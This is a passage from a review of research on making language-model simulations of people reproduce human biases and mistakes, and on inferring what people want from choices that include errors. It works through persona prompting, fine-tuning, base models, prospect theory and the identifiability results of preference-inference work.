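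Models copied a human preference less often when doing so reduced their expected winnings. *Mimicry without understanding* also tested models with two invented currencies of equal value, telling them that people preferred one. The share of simulated agents that followed this preference was 37.5% when it cost nothing and 17.0% when it halved their expected winnings.

In all of these experiments, the prompt described the bias. Nobody has shown whether training a model on research about a bias leads it to make the mistake or give the textbook answer. To find out, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical base models, one without the psychology literature, and give both the same problems.

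## Methods for making simulations err as people do

Builders have tried to make simulations less rational by changing the prompt, the model or its answers. Many of these methods only reproduce an error the builder already described. If a persona prompt says that Denise never switches supplier, her twin will probably stay on the expensive tariff, but the builder learns nothing from that. A more useful method would also predict errors the builder had not described, such as a mistake in how she responds to a default option in her pension.

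### Asking for a bias

Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, tried prompts with and without a named trait in the ultimatum game. One player proposes a split of $10, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer. The researchers had GPT-4 respond to each possible offer ten times as "a human called Jerry", and again as a Jerry "who cares a lot about fairness". They trained a small neural network to imitate each Jerry, and a simulated proposer learned by trial and error what to offer. The proposer ended up keeping $8 with the plain Jerry, who rejected offers below $2, and settled on a roughly even split with the fair Jerry.

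The fair Jerry's refusals only show that GPT-4 followed the prompt. The plain Jerry's refusals are closer to a prediction, but economists have written about this game for decades, and GPT-4 may have learned the usual result from their work. The plain Jerry also accepted low offers slightly too readily, since people often turn down offers below $3.

A general instruction to err as people do seems to achieve less. Peng and colleagues prompted their twins to allow for cognitive limitations and biases, but the twins stayed hyper-rational. Such an instruction doesn't specify which mistakes to make or how often.

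### Stating that a person doesn't know

When Denise guesses that 35 African countries belong to the United Nations, she works from whatever she does know, perhaps a half-remembered map, and doesn't have to suppress the correct number, 54. A model told to answer as someone who doesn't know the number has to avoid using 54 and then find a plausible wrong answer, and the instruction doesn't help it find one.

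Even the first step, getting a model to set aside what it knows, is difficult. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five recent OpenAI and Google models play people who had never heard of an obscure product or organisation, such as psyllium husk, a food supplement. The simulated people rated each one from 1 to 7, along with an invented counterpart ("Psyllyer humb") that the models didn't recognise. In a separate check on two of the models, the simulated people never claimed to know the real item. But they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher, on average, than the invented ones.

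For real items with a bad record, the average difference was only 0.08, but this average hides two opposite effects, so it doesn't show that little leaked. Suppose that being real adds *f* to an item's rating, while its record adds *s* if it is good and subtracts *s* if it is bad. The differences for good and bad records are then *f* + *s* and *f* − *s*. For household chemicals they were 0.285 and −0.565, so *f* is −0.14 and *s* is 0.43, and the ratings mostly followed the chemicals' actual records. For brands they were 0.505 and 0.631, so *f* is 0.57 and *s* is −0.06, and the simulated people preferred real brands whether their records were good or bad.

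Lee and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk might still prefer it to "Psyllyer humb", because a husk sounds like part of a plant. Some of the 0.32 points may therefore be realistic.

The information a model should ignore can also be in its prompt. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes a game character who speaks no Spanish and overhears two mechanics say, in Spanish, that there is a mirror in the warehouse. When a companion asks what they said, the character mentions the mirror and the warehouse. Across 11 open-weight models, characters used information from speech they couldn't understand at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing. Most of the models correctly answered a separate question about whether the character could understand the speech.

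Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake, but some made it more often when Zhang changed the layout of the scene, the character description and the wording of the prompt. The rate rose from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Giving the model only what the character could perceive prevented the mistake. A builder can likewise withhold a price list that Denise hasn't read, but can't withhold facts that the model learned in training.

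### Simulated students

Simulated students provide the clearest test of knowledge gaps, because researchers can specify what a student gets wrong and check whether the mistake survives a lesson. Take the pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. Her teacher might explain borrowing, address some other misunderstanding, or just say that the answer is wrong. If she really has the misconception, she should correct herself mainly after the explanation of borrowing. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* measures this with

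*F*(own) − ½[*F*(other) + *F*(none)],

where *F* is the share of cases in which the simulated pupil switches to the right answer after feedback about its own misconception, about another one, or about none in particular. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched 91%, 89% and 73% of the time, so it scored 0.91 − 0.81 = 0.10. None of the seven models scored above 0.14, and the best problem-solvers were close to zero.

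The prompt gave each model the pupil's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. That made the test harder but doesn't fully explain the failure. When the researchers asked the simulated pupils to explain their answers first, several of the stronger models gave reasoning that fitted the misconception, yet still abandoned it after any kind of correction.

Fine-tuning helped much more than changes to the prompt. The researchers generated examples of pupils who changed their answers only after the relevant explanation, and trained two small models on them. The scores rose by 0.555 and 0.447 on the arithmetic problems, and by 0.250 and 0.090 on a second set of questions. But the researchers had decided in advance how a pupil should respond. Real children sometimes correct a slip as soon as they hear that it is wrong, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model behaves more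 like them.

Yuan and colleagues recommend specifying which facts, strategies and resources a simulated student can use at each moment. Xu and colleagues gave their simulated pupils detailed profiles that included misconceptions, but the pupils still showed too much knowledge. To see when this recurs, they returned to situations where it had happened and asked several models the teacher's question again. In the subtraction exercise, GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original pupil, broke the profile again in 62% of trials when it received only the question, and in 70% to 90% when the earlier conversation was included in some form. A builder who tests a twin's ignorance with single questions may therefore overestimate how reliably it will keep to its profile in a conversation.

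More capable models generally broke the profile less often, whereas in the feedback study, models that were better at solving problems were worse at simulating pupils. The difference may come from the prompts, since a capable model can follow an explicit description of a misconception but tends to solve the problem if it is given only a wrong answer. More reasoning didn't reliably help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 broke the profile slightly more often in conversations.

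Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, tried to remove the knowledge itself. They trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to give plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about Python programming, then tested it on other questions about the same topics. Its accuracy fell from about 85% to 75% after the lightest training, and below 50% after the heaviest. Retraining it on the right answers or on a coach's explanations restored some of the lost accuracy.

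Training a model on wrong answers gets closer to real ignorance than an instruction does, but Song and colleagues didn't compare the model's mistakes with students' mistakes. A beginner's errors follow from her beliefs about Python and may be quite different from the wrong answers used in training. The method would also be cumbersome for digital twins, because each person would need an altered model instead of a different prompt.

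Developers who train a simulator on real students' work don't have to invent the mistakes. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) lists several projects that fine-tuned models to predict errors in mathematics. *StudentSim* comes closer to a digital twin. It trains each simulator on one learner's records and tests it on other records from the same learner. Such a simulator could in principle learn a misconception that no teacher had identified.

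### Starting from a base model

Kang argues that simulating users is a different problem from building assistants, and that researchers often blame language models in general for failures that come from telling an assistant to play a person. Kang would use a base model, because post-training tends to make models worse at predicting people.

Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so Kang gives them a first-person life story to continue. A base model writes these stories in response to open requests such as "Tell me about yourself". Kang then matches the invented narrators to real survey respondents by traits such as age and income. On Pew surveys, the matched narrators' opinions were closer to people's than those produced by existing persona prompts. With longer stories, they also reproduced people's exaggerated beliefs about how the other political party sees them. Kang hadn't written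 that error into the prompts, although studies of it may have been in the training text. The narrators aren't digital twins, because they only resemble the respondents.

In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of conversations. In one example, a user planning a day out wanted somewhere with outdoor seating, and the other speaker opened by asking how they were. The real user and the base model both said only that they were fine, while the post-trained model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating. Across model families, post-trained simulators stated three to seven times as many preferences per message as people did.

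Base models sometimes go off topic or lose track of what the user wanted. Kang and colleagues therefore had a base model write several replies and an assistant model choose one without rewriting it. This kept nearly all of the base model's variety.

It doesn't solve the problem of excess knowledge. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of model struggle to "unknow" things, though base models reproduce many common false beliefs and faulty methods, usually less often than people. They are exploring a supervisor that would estimate how likely a person is to know a given fact. If the supervisor estimated a 50% chance that a traveller understands resort fees, it would accept answers that use the definition half the time, and otherwise ask the model to answer again without using it. This might produce the right number of uninformed travellers, but the second request relies on telling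 the model to act as if it lacks the knowledge, and knowledge still leaked into the ratings of real and invented products when models were told this.

Kang and colleagues also suggest moving the simulated date forward and asking what the person did. This could help twins reproduce inertia, because people often don't do what they say they will. Denise's twin might say yes when asked in January whether she will switch tariffs, but answer that she never got round to it when asked in March whether she did. They report no test of this idea.

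### Training on human choices

A builder can also train a model on the choices people made, including their mistakes. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on Psych-101. This dataset covers 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. Only the participants' responses counted towards the training objective, so the model learned to predict choices rather than the experimenters' instructions. The training added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original model's.

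On participants left out of the training data, Centaur's average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama. This means Centaur typically gave a person's actual response a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. Centaur also outperformed specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers had such a model to compare.

Centaur learned the biases in its data without anyone having to list them. Binz and colleagues also tested whether it could predict behaviour in unfamiliar tasks. They used a familiar learning task with a new story, a choice among three slot machines when training had included none with exactly three, and logical reasoning problems, which they had kept out of the training data. Centaur predicted behaviour better than Llama on all of them. On the logic problems, its penalty for poor predictions was 1.65, compared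 with 1.92 for Llama.

The logic result comes closest of these to predicting an unknown error, but part of the gain may come from lower confidence. Training on millions of inconsistent human choices could make a model less certain in general, which lowers the penalty without helping it predict which mistakes people will make. Checking whether Centaur also picked the participants' actual answers more often would help to separate the two explanations. On Schröder and colleagues' reworded moral scenarios, Centaur did little better than Llama.

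Centaur's results are also a poor guide to how well it would work as a twin. In most of its tests, the model was given the participant's earlier choices in the same task, whereas a twin usually has to predict a person's answers to new questions from their answers to quite different ones. Fine-tuning under conditions closer to a twin's improved results on survey questions for Park and colleagues, but Peng and colleagues found no significant improvement.

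### Adding a formula for the bias

Cumulative prospect theory already describes some common departures from expected value, so a builder could use it to calculate a twin's choice. Let *x* be the number of minutes by which a traveller arrives earlier than she expected, with a negative number if she is later. The value she puts on this is

*v*(*x*) = *x*^*α* if *x* ≥ 0,
*v*(*x*) = −*λ*(−*x*)^*β* if *x* < 0,

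and she treats a probability *p* as if it were

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*γ* / [*p*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*]^(1/*γ*).

If *α* and *β* are below 1, each further minute matters less than the one before. If *λ* is above 1, then, other things being equal, a delay counts for more than the same amount of time saved.

Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models*, estimated *α* = 0.40, *β* = 0.64 and *λ* = 1.43 from simulated travellers, and took *γ* = 0.74 from earlier research. Suppose one route always takes the same time, while another is equally likely to take either of two times, with the same average. The steady route might arrive 5 minutes early, and the other 10 minutes early or exactly when expected. Since *w*(0.5) is 0.47, the steady route is worth 5^0.40 = 1.90 and the risky one 0.47 × 10^0.40 = 1.18. If the same numbers are delays, the steady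 route is worth −1.43 × 5^0.64 = −4.01 and the risky one −2.93. The traveller prefers the steady route when both save time and the risky one when both make her late. The paper turns these values into probabilities with

P(steady) = 1 / (1 + e^(*V*(risky) − *V*(steady))),

which gives 67% for the early arrivals and 25% for the late ones.

A formula like this inserts a known bias, but it can predict how the size of the bias changes with the odds and the delays. In a full hybrid, the language model would work out the times, the odds and the traveller's expectations from a description of the routes, and the formula would then determine the choice. The formula's parameters would have to come from the traveller's own decisions, and Han and colleagues say the main obstacle is collecting enough data on individuals.

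The researchers used the two parts in the opposite order. They had GPT-5 play 3,000 travellers, then fitted the theory to its choices. They had already written the travellers' attitudes to risk into ten profiles, such as a cautious retired worker and a vlogger who enjoys uncertainty. In the experiments where both routes arrived early, the risk-seeking travellers never took the steadier route, which shows little more than that GPT-5 followed their profiles.

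The five most cautious types chose the steadier route 90% of the time when both routes saved time, but only 56% when both risked lateness. This change is more interesting because the profiles didn't mention it. It isn't always a bias, though. In one experiment the steadier route was certain to be late, so a retired worker with a hospital appointment had a good reason to gamble on the other.

Han and colleagues also used their parameters to predict the choices of real travellers in a 2011 study. The total squared error was 0.068, compared with 0.081 for parameters estimated from that study's respondents. This result is encouraging, but the difference is too small to show that simulated travellers are a better source of parameters than real ones.

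### Correcting the answers afterwards

The last method leaves the twins unchanged and adjusts their answers using a small human sample. Zhang and Ma tested this on personality questionnaires, using the answers of 25% or 50% of the participants to correct the twins of the rest. One correction, a regression that adjusted for each question's average and the twin's original answer, removed most of the difference between twins and people in average trait scores but barely changed the correlation between their answers to individual questions.

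Simple algebra explains why. If *T* is a twin's answer to a question and *Y* is the person's, then for any constant *a* and any positive *b*,

corr(*Y*, *a* + *bT*) = corr(*Y*, *T*).

Shifting and stretching the twins' answers can correct their average and spread, but it leaves the twins in the same order. Zhang and Ma also tried to match the whole distribution of the twins' answers to people's, and this lowered the correlations, probably because the method assigned answers at random. If half of the twins answer 4 and people's answers run from 1 to 7, some of those twins have to move to 2 and others to 6, and choosing them at random adds noise.

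A correction can reveal a bias that the builder didn't expect, but only if a sample of real people answers the same question as the twins. If every twin switches tariffs after a new letter but only 20 of 100 sampled customers do, the supplier can lower its forecast, but it still can't tell whether a particular customer outside the sample will switch.

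## Inferring what people want when their choices are mistaken

Suppose Denise gives an AI system access to her bank account and asks it to spend her money as she would want. Her statements show that she overpays for energy by £180 a year and gives £720 a year to a hospice. The system should stop the overpayment and keep the donation. But both leave her poorer with no recorded benefit, so the statements don't show which is a mistake and which is something she cares about.

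This is a small case of value alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people want or would endorse, as distinct from behaving as they behave. Few people could write out everything they want, so researchers try to infer it from their choices, a task they call inverse reinforcement learning. Any such method needs a model of human error, to separate the choices that express a want from those that are slips. (So does Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate what humanity would want.)

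Accurate prediction doesn't remove the need to infer what people want. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and is meant to learn her preferences and keep the kitchen stocked. If she finishes a packet of biscuits every night and regrets it every morning, a pantry that predicts her perfectly will keep buying biscuits. The paper also describes an algorithm that automates a radiologist's work. It learns to predict the diagnoses she makes on the spot, when she may be tired, although its developers want the ones she would make on reflection.

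### Treating mistakes as noise

The usual model of error is noisy rationality. It assumes that a person chooses option *a* with probability

P(*a*) ∝ exp(*β* · *U*(*a*)),

where *U*(*a*) is how much she values the option and *β* is how reliably she picks what she values. If *β* is zero, she chooses at random, and as *β* grows, she comes closer to always taking the best option. Given a record of her choices, a system can work backwards to the values that would make those choices most likely. Developers often use the same formula to turn human comparisons of a model's answers into rewards for post-training.

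With two options, the formula always gives the better one a probability of at least one half, so it cannot represent a person who usually picks the worse one. Denise could have changed her tariff in any month since last winter but never has, so the model infers that she prefers to pay more.

Her lunches cause a different problem. The canteen at her work offers cake or fruit, and she can choose at the counter or order a week ahead. At the counter she takes cake 80% of the time, but when she orders ahead she picks it only 20% of the time. With *β* set to 1, the counter choices imply

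*U*(cake) − *U*(fruit) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39,

and the advance orders imply −1.39. The model has inferred opposite values for the same person. If the system pools equal numbers of both kinds of choice, cake and fruit each come up half the time, and the difference is zero. It then treats Denise as indifferent, although she leans strongly one way on both occasions. More data won't help, because it only makes the system more confident of the zero.

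### Present bias or new information

A builder might suspect present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. Let *c* be the pleasure of the cake and *h* the later health benefit of the fruit, and suppose Denise multiplies everything that isn't immediate by *b*, a number between 0 and 1. At the counter only the pleasure is immediate. A week ahead, both are in the future. Her choices then imply

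*c* − *bh* = 1.39 and *b*(*c* − *h*) = −1.39.

Setting *b* to 0.5 gives a *c* of 5.55 and an *h* of 8.32, so the model infers that Denise has a lasting preference for fruit, which she abandons when the cake is in front of her. Any other *b* between 0 and 1 also makes *h* larger than *c*. The model gets this result because it treats the extra weight on the present as the error. Someone who thinks people undervalue pleasure when they plan meals could instead treat the advance orders as the error.

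There is also an explanation in which Denise makes no mistakes at all. Suppose stress gives her heartburn, and cake makes it much worse. On a good day cake is worth £1 more to her than fruit, and on a bad day it is worth £10 less. One time in five, she can already see a week ahead that the day will be quiet, so she orders cake. The rest of the time she faces a one in four chance of a bad day, and cake is worth

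0.75 × £1 − 0.25 × £10 = −£1.75

compared with fruit, so she orders fruit. By lunchtime she can tell how she feels, and four days out of five she feels well enough for cake. This produces exactly the same 80% and 20%. A system that assumed present bias and replaced her cake with fruit would make her worse off on four days out of five.

Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, examine how much such data can prove when a person learns something between the two choices. For a common class of preferences, the data prove that she is inconsistent only if her later ranking of two options always reverses her earlier one. Researchers rarely observe this. But Strack and Taubinsky show that researchers can detect inconsistency when people can put prices on the options. Denise, for example, could state each time how much more she would pay for cake than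 for fruit. In the heartburn story, her answers average −£1.20 both a week ahead and at the counter, because new information changes individual answers but not their average. If she were present-biased, the average would be higher at the counter.

Some reversals are hard to explain by new information. Columbia University's *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture slides, describes an experiment in which 60% of thirsty participants preferred juice now to twice as much in five minutes. When both options were delayed by another twenty minutes, only 30% chose the smaller drink. The participants seem unlikely to learn anything in those twenty minutes that would explain the change. But not everyone is present-biased. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated present bias from other causes of reversals and found that at least half of the participants were consistent over time. A system that assumed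 present bias in everyone would therefore try to correct many people who had made no mistake.

### Inferring wants and biases together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a system that infers a person's wants, beliefs and biases at the same time. It models the person as discounting a reward *d* steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + *kd*). If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23).

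In their simulated town, a walker sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She may have failed to foresee the temptation, since a walker who foresaw it would take a longer route that avoids the shop. The system also allows for false beliefs. For example, the walker may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it had closed. The system assigns a probability to each combination of wants, beliefs and biases according to how well it explains the route.

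In one test, the walker went to the doughnut shop twice and took the longer route to the café once. A noisy-rational model infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as a random slip. The system of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, since someone who liked doughnuts best would have had no reason to take the longer route. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also said she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is indistinguishable from an even split and only weakly supports the system's answer. But it shows that many people don't assume that what someone chooses most often is what she wants most.

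The system can only find the kinds of error its designers included. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) added a different kind by modelling people who plan only part of the way before acting, which allowed the system to infer a goal from a plan that failed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who chooses badly at first and improves with practice. It proves that some methods will recover such a person's preferences under certain assumptions about how she learns, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

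### What a complete record leaves open

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano imagines a system with unlimited computing power and unlimited data, in the form of a table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations. A perfect digital twin would amount to such a table. The "easy" problem is to use the table to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants, and he considered it wide open.

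Christiano points out that making a model of a person more accurate, which is normally an improvement, can at best produce a perfect mimic, while people will want AI systems to make better decisions than they do. To improve on the person, a system needs a model of her mistakes that identifies which parts of her behaviour to discard. Christiano called this model "the main affair" and expected it to be about as hard to write down as a complete model of her behaviour. Simple models of error can work for a narrow task such as driving across town, but probably not for designing a city.

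He also worried that cognitive science might show the question to be badly defined. The most principled answer to what the brain optimises may be reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's values. Infante and colleagues' doubts about a rational agent hidden inside each person support this worry.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. If her behaviour is *π*, any pair that satisfies

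*p*(*R*) = *π*

explains everything she does. A great many pairs do. The table applies their construction to Denise, who overpays for energy and gives to the hospice.

| Planner | Reward | What a system would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Keep the tariff and the donation |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Change both |
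| Indifferent: acts as she does whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Sensible, but prone to inertia | Values money and the hospice | Switch tariff, keep the donation |
| The reverse of the sensible planner | Dislikes money and the hospice | Find the dearest tariff, cancel the donation |

All five pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so observing Denise further can't tell them apart. Mindermann and Armstrong add that a system with no other assumptions can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, under some reward function that remains possible, it falls short of the best result by at least half as much as the worst possible choice could.

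Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. To test this remedy, Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity *K* of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits Denise must contain enough information to generate her behaviour. The first three pairs in the table contain little else, so in any reasonable programming language

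*K*(one of the first three) ≤ *K*(any pair that fits) + *c*,

where *c* is small. Simplicity therefore gives a system no reason to reject them. Nor does it count against the last pair, which differs from the sensible one only by two minus signs.

They also argue, without a full proof, that the sensible pair is more complex than the first three. It has to specify the size of every bias in every situation, including why anchoring affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle questions people disagree about. In one study they cite, participants gave different answers about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

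No reasonable observer would conclude that Denise hates money and is bad at getting rid of it. Mindermann and Armstrong agree, and infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because they can't come from observation alone. Despite the theorem, a builder can still infer what people want, but has to supply some of these assumptions.

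### Supplying the missing assumptions

One way to rely less on assumptions about people's biases is to let the system learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, explain the appeal with a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month before the deadline and still finishes late. She underestimated how long the work would take, but a system that assumes present bias might infer that she enjoys writing through the night and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

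Shah and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the planning of simulated people who moved around small grids in search of rewards. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they first gave the system tasks labelled with the person's goals, so that it could learn her biases before inferring her goals in other tasks. In the other, they started with a perfect planner and adjusted it to fit her behaviour. The table gives the results for a simulated person with present bias who doesn't foresee her own temptations. The last column is the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect for her by pursuing the inferred goals.

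| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 60.1% | 86.4% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 59.4% | 74.4% |
| Learn biases from tasks with known goals | 58.6% | 91.1% |
| Learn biases, starting from perfect planning | 61.8% | 87.5% |
| Learn biases with no such assumption | 71.1% | 2.6% |

The last method predicted the person's actions best but was almost useless for working out what she wanted. Nothing ruled out strange pairs of planner and reward, so it found one that fitted her behaviour and had little to do with her goals. A developer who compared these systems by predictive accuracy alone would choose the one worst at inferring her goals. A company could make the same mistake by picking a twin to act for its customers because the twin predicts them well.

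The two methods that learned biases with an extra assumption collected 89.5% and 86.4% of the reward, averaged over the 12 kinds of simulated person. The method that assumed noisy rationality collected 79.7%, and the one that assumed perfect planning collected 67.0%. Shah and colleagues were still cautious, because the neural networks were poor planners. For a person who planned perfectly, an exact model collected 98.1%, while the learned models collected about 87%. Today's networks are much more capable, but they would need the same extra assumptions.

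Those assumptions are plausible for Denise, within limits. Most people act roughly in their own interests, and a system could learn about her inertia from cases where her goal is obvious, such as a choice between two identical products at different prices. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of tasks.

### When a mistake is informative

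Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that errors can reveal more about what a person wants than rational choices would, if the system models those errors correctly. In one of their examples, a driver who plans well ahead merges behind another car whether or not she likes speed, so her driving reveals nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake by going off the road if she loves speed, and merges if she doesn't.

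In the simulation, the driver could have any of four sets of preferences. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead gave the system almost no information about which set she had, while watching one who planned three steps ahead gave, on average, about as much information as narrowing the four sets down to two.

Denise's lunches work the same way. If she had no present bias, *b* would be 1, and both choices would depend only on *c* − *h*. The system could learn that she prefers fruit, but not how much she enjoys cake. With a *b* of 0.5, the two choices give different equations, and the system can work out *c* and *h* separately. It might then look for a healthy dessert she would like as much as cake.

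The benefit depends on having the right model. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the initial guess. But an approximate model of the right kind of bias was often much better than assuming noise. If the builder thought Denise's *b* was 0.8 rather than 0.5, the inferred preference for fruit would shrink from 2.77 to 1.73, but the system would still choose fruit. If heartburn were the true explanation of her choices, no value of *b* would be right.

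All of these results come from simulations with a limited number of possible goals. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that in the general case, if people discount the future in the way Evans and colleagues assumed, their behaviour doesn't reveal enough about their wants to determine what would be best for them. Knowing the kind of bias narrows down what a person might want, but it may not be enough to identify it.

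### Asking and experimenting

A system doesn't have to rely on watching. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study what it could learn by intervening. Suppose a café serves a good meal 40% of the time, and a customer remembers every good meal correctly but half of the bad ones as good. She experiences the café as good

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%

of the time, and behaves exactly like an unbiased customer of a café where 70% of meals really are good. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can't tell these two customers apart, however long it watches. An observer who also had a record of the meals could.

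An observer can detect other biases by controlling the customer's outcomes. Suppose she dismisses bad meals more readily the more she already likes the café, which is a form of confirmation bias. If the observer arranged a long run of bad meals, an unbiased customer would stop going, but this one would keep coming back. In simulations, such tests needed 16 to 27 rounds. Biechy and colleagues don't recommend them for real users, who would lose patience, and they would prohibit faking outcomes altogether. A builder could instead run the test on a faithful digital twin, but not on a hyper-rational one, which would leave the café as an unbiased customer would.

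Asking people what they want is usually easier than inferring it from their choices. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a method that puts a system's guesses about a person's preferences into ordinary language so that she can correct them. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, this feedback sometimes improved predictions of their choices and consistently made people more willing to endorse the system's account of them. Endorsement is closer than prediction to what value alignment requires, but it isn't conclusive, because people's descriptions of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order. Still, Denise could settle the questions about the tariff and the hospice in one sentence, so there is little reason for a system that can ask her to guess.

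### How language models interpret choices

Language models may already have picked up many of people's normative assumptions from text. Liu and colleagues tested how models infer preferences, using an experiment that Jern and colleagues had run on people in 2017. Participants saw 47 choices that another person had made between groups of sweets. The chosen group always included a sweet called X, and participants ranked the choices by how strongly they suggested that the person liked X. For example, taking X instead of two other sweets is better evidence than taking X when nothing else was on offer. In a second version, the items were electric shocks. This changes the inference, because choosing one shock over two is little evidence of liking it.

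The people's rankings closely matched those of rational models, with a correlation of 0.98 for sweets. Rational models assume that the chooser is noisily rational and infer her preferences from her choices. Liu and colleagues had language models from 2024 compare all 1,081 pairs of choices, then built a ranking from the results. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. Without reasoning, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.51.

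GPT-4o therefore interpreted choices much as people do, by assuming that the chooser was rational. A model that does this won't infer that Denise hates money, which is reassuring about the strangest pairs in Mindermann and Armstrong's construction. The result doesn't show that the model would recognise her inertia, because the experiment contains no obvious mistakes and the score measures agreement with other observers, who could all be wrong about what the chooser likes.

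People can stop assuming that someone is acting rationally when the behaviour makes little sense otherwise. In another experiment by Evans and colleagues, 120 participants had already seen the walker go to the vegetarian café twice. When she then stopped for doughnuts on the way there, they rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation. Other participants, who hadn't seen those earlier visits, more often suggested that she preferred that doughnut shop or didn't know about a closer one. It would be useful to test whether language models also drop the assumption of rationality at the right moment.

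### Being biased and understanding bias

Post-training makes models behave less like people. It might also make them worse at understanding people, in which case training a model to be a better assistant could leave it less able to work out what its users want.

A system can represent a bias without having it, just as a doctor can diagnose colour blindness without being colour-blind. Ho and Griffiths make a related distinction between forward models, which predict what people will do, and inverse models, which infer beliefs and goals from what they did. A system that manages Denise's money needs both kinds of model, but it doesn't need to share her inertia.

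Having a bias also doesn't guarantee that a person can see it in others. Liu and colleagues cite research finding that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they are themselves. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a study of health apps, also found that people were poor at predicting how others would behave in scenarios described to them. Making a model err more like a person might therefore do little to improve its understanding of errors.

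The evidence on models themselves is mixed. In the gambling study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o was about as over-rational in predicting people's choices as in making its own, which suggests that the two failings occur together. However, it predicted less rational choices for monkeys, which shows that it could represent departures from expected value but expected too few of them from people. In Shapira and colleagues' bargaining games, assistants still did worse than base models when asked what a human would do. In SimBench, assistants estimated groups' answers better than base models did, though the scoring favoured the assistants. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper reporting that language models can predict the results of social science experiments.

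Zhang's game characters offer a clearer example of models having one ability without the other. Most of the models could report that a character didn't understand Spanish, but they didn't act on that gap in knowledge. This is a serious fault in a digital twin that is supposed to predict its person, but it may not matter in an assistant, which only needs to take account of what the person doesn't know.

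None of these studies compares a base model with its post-trained version on the most important task here, inferring what someone wants from choices that include mistakes. Researchers could test this with simulated shoppers whose wants and biases they set. Each version of the model would make its own choices in the shopper's situation, predict what the shopper does next, and state what the shopper wants. If post-training changed only the model's own choices, becoming less human-like would not make an assistant worse at understanding what people want. If it also made the model mistake a shopper's inertia for a preference, developers would have a reason to change how they train assistants, even if they never intend to build a twin.
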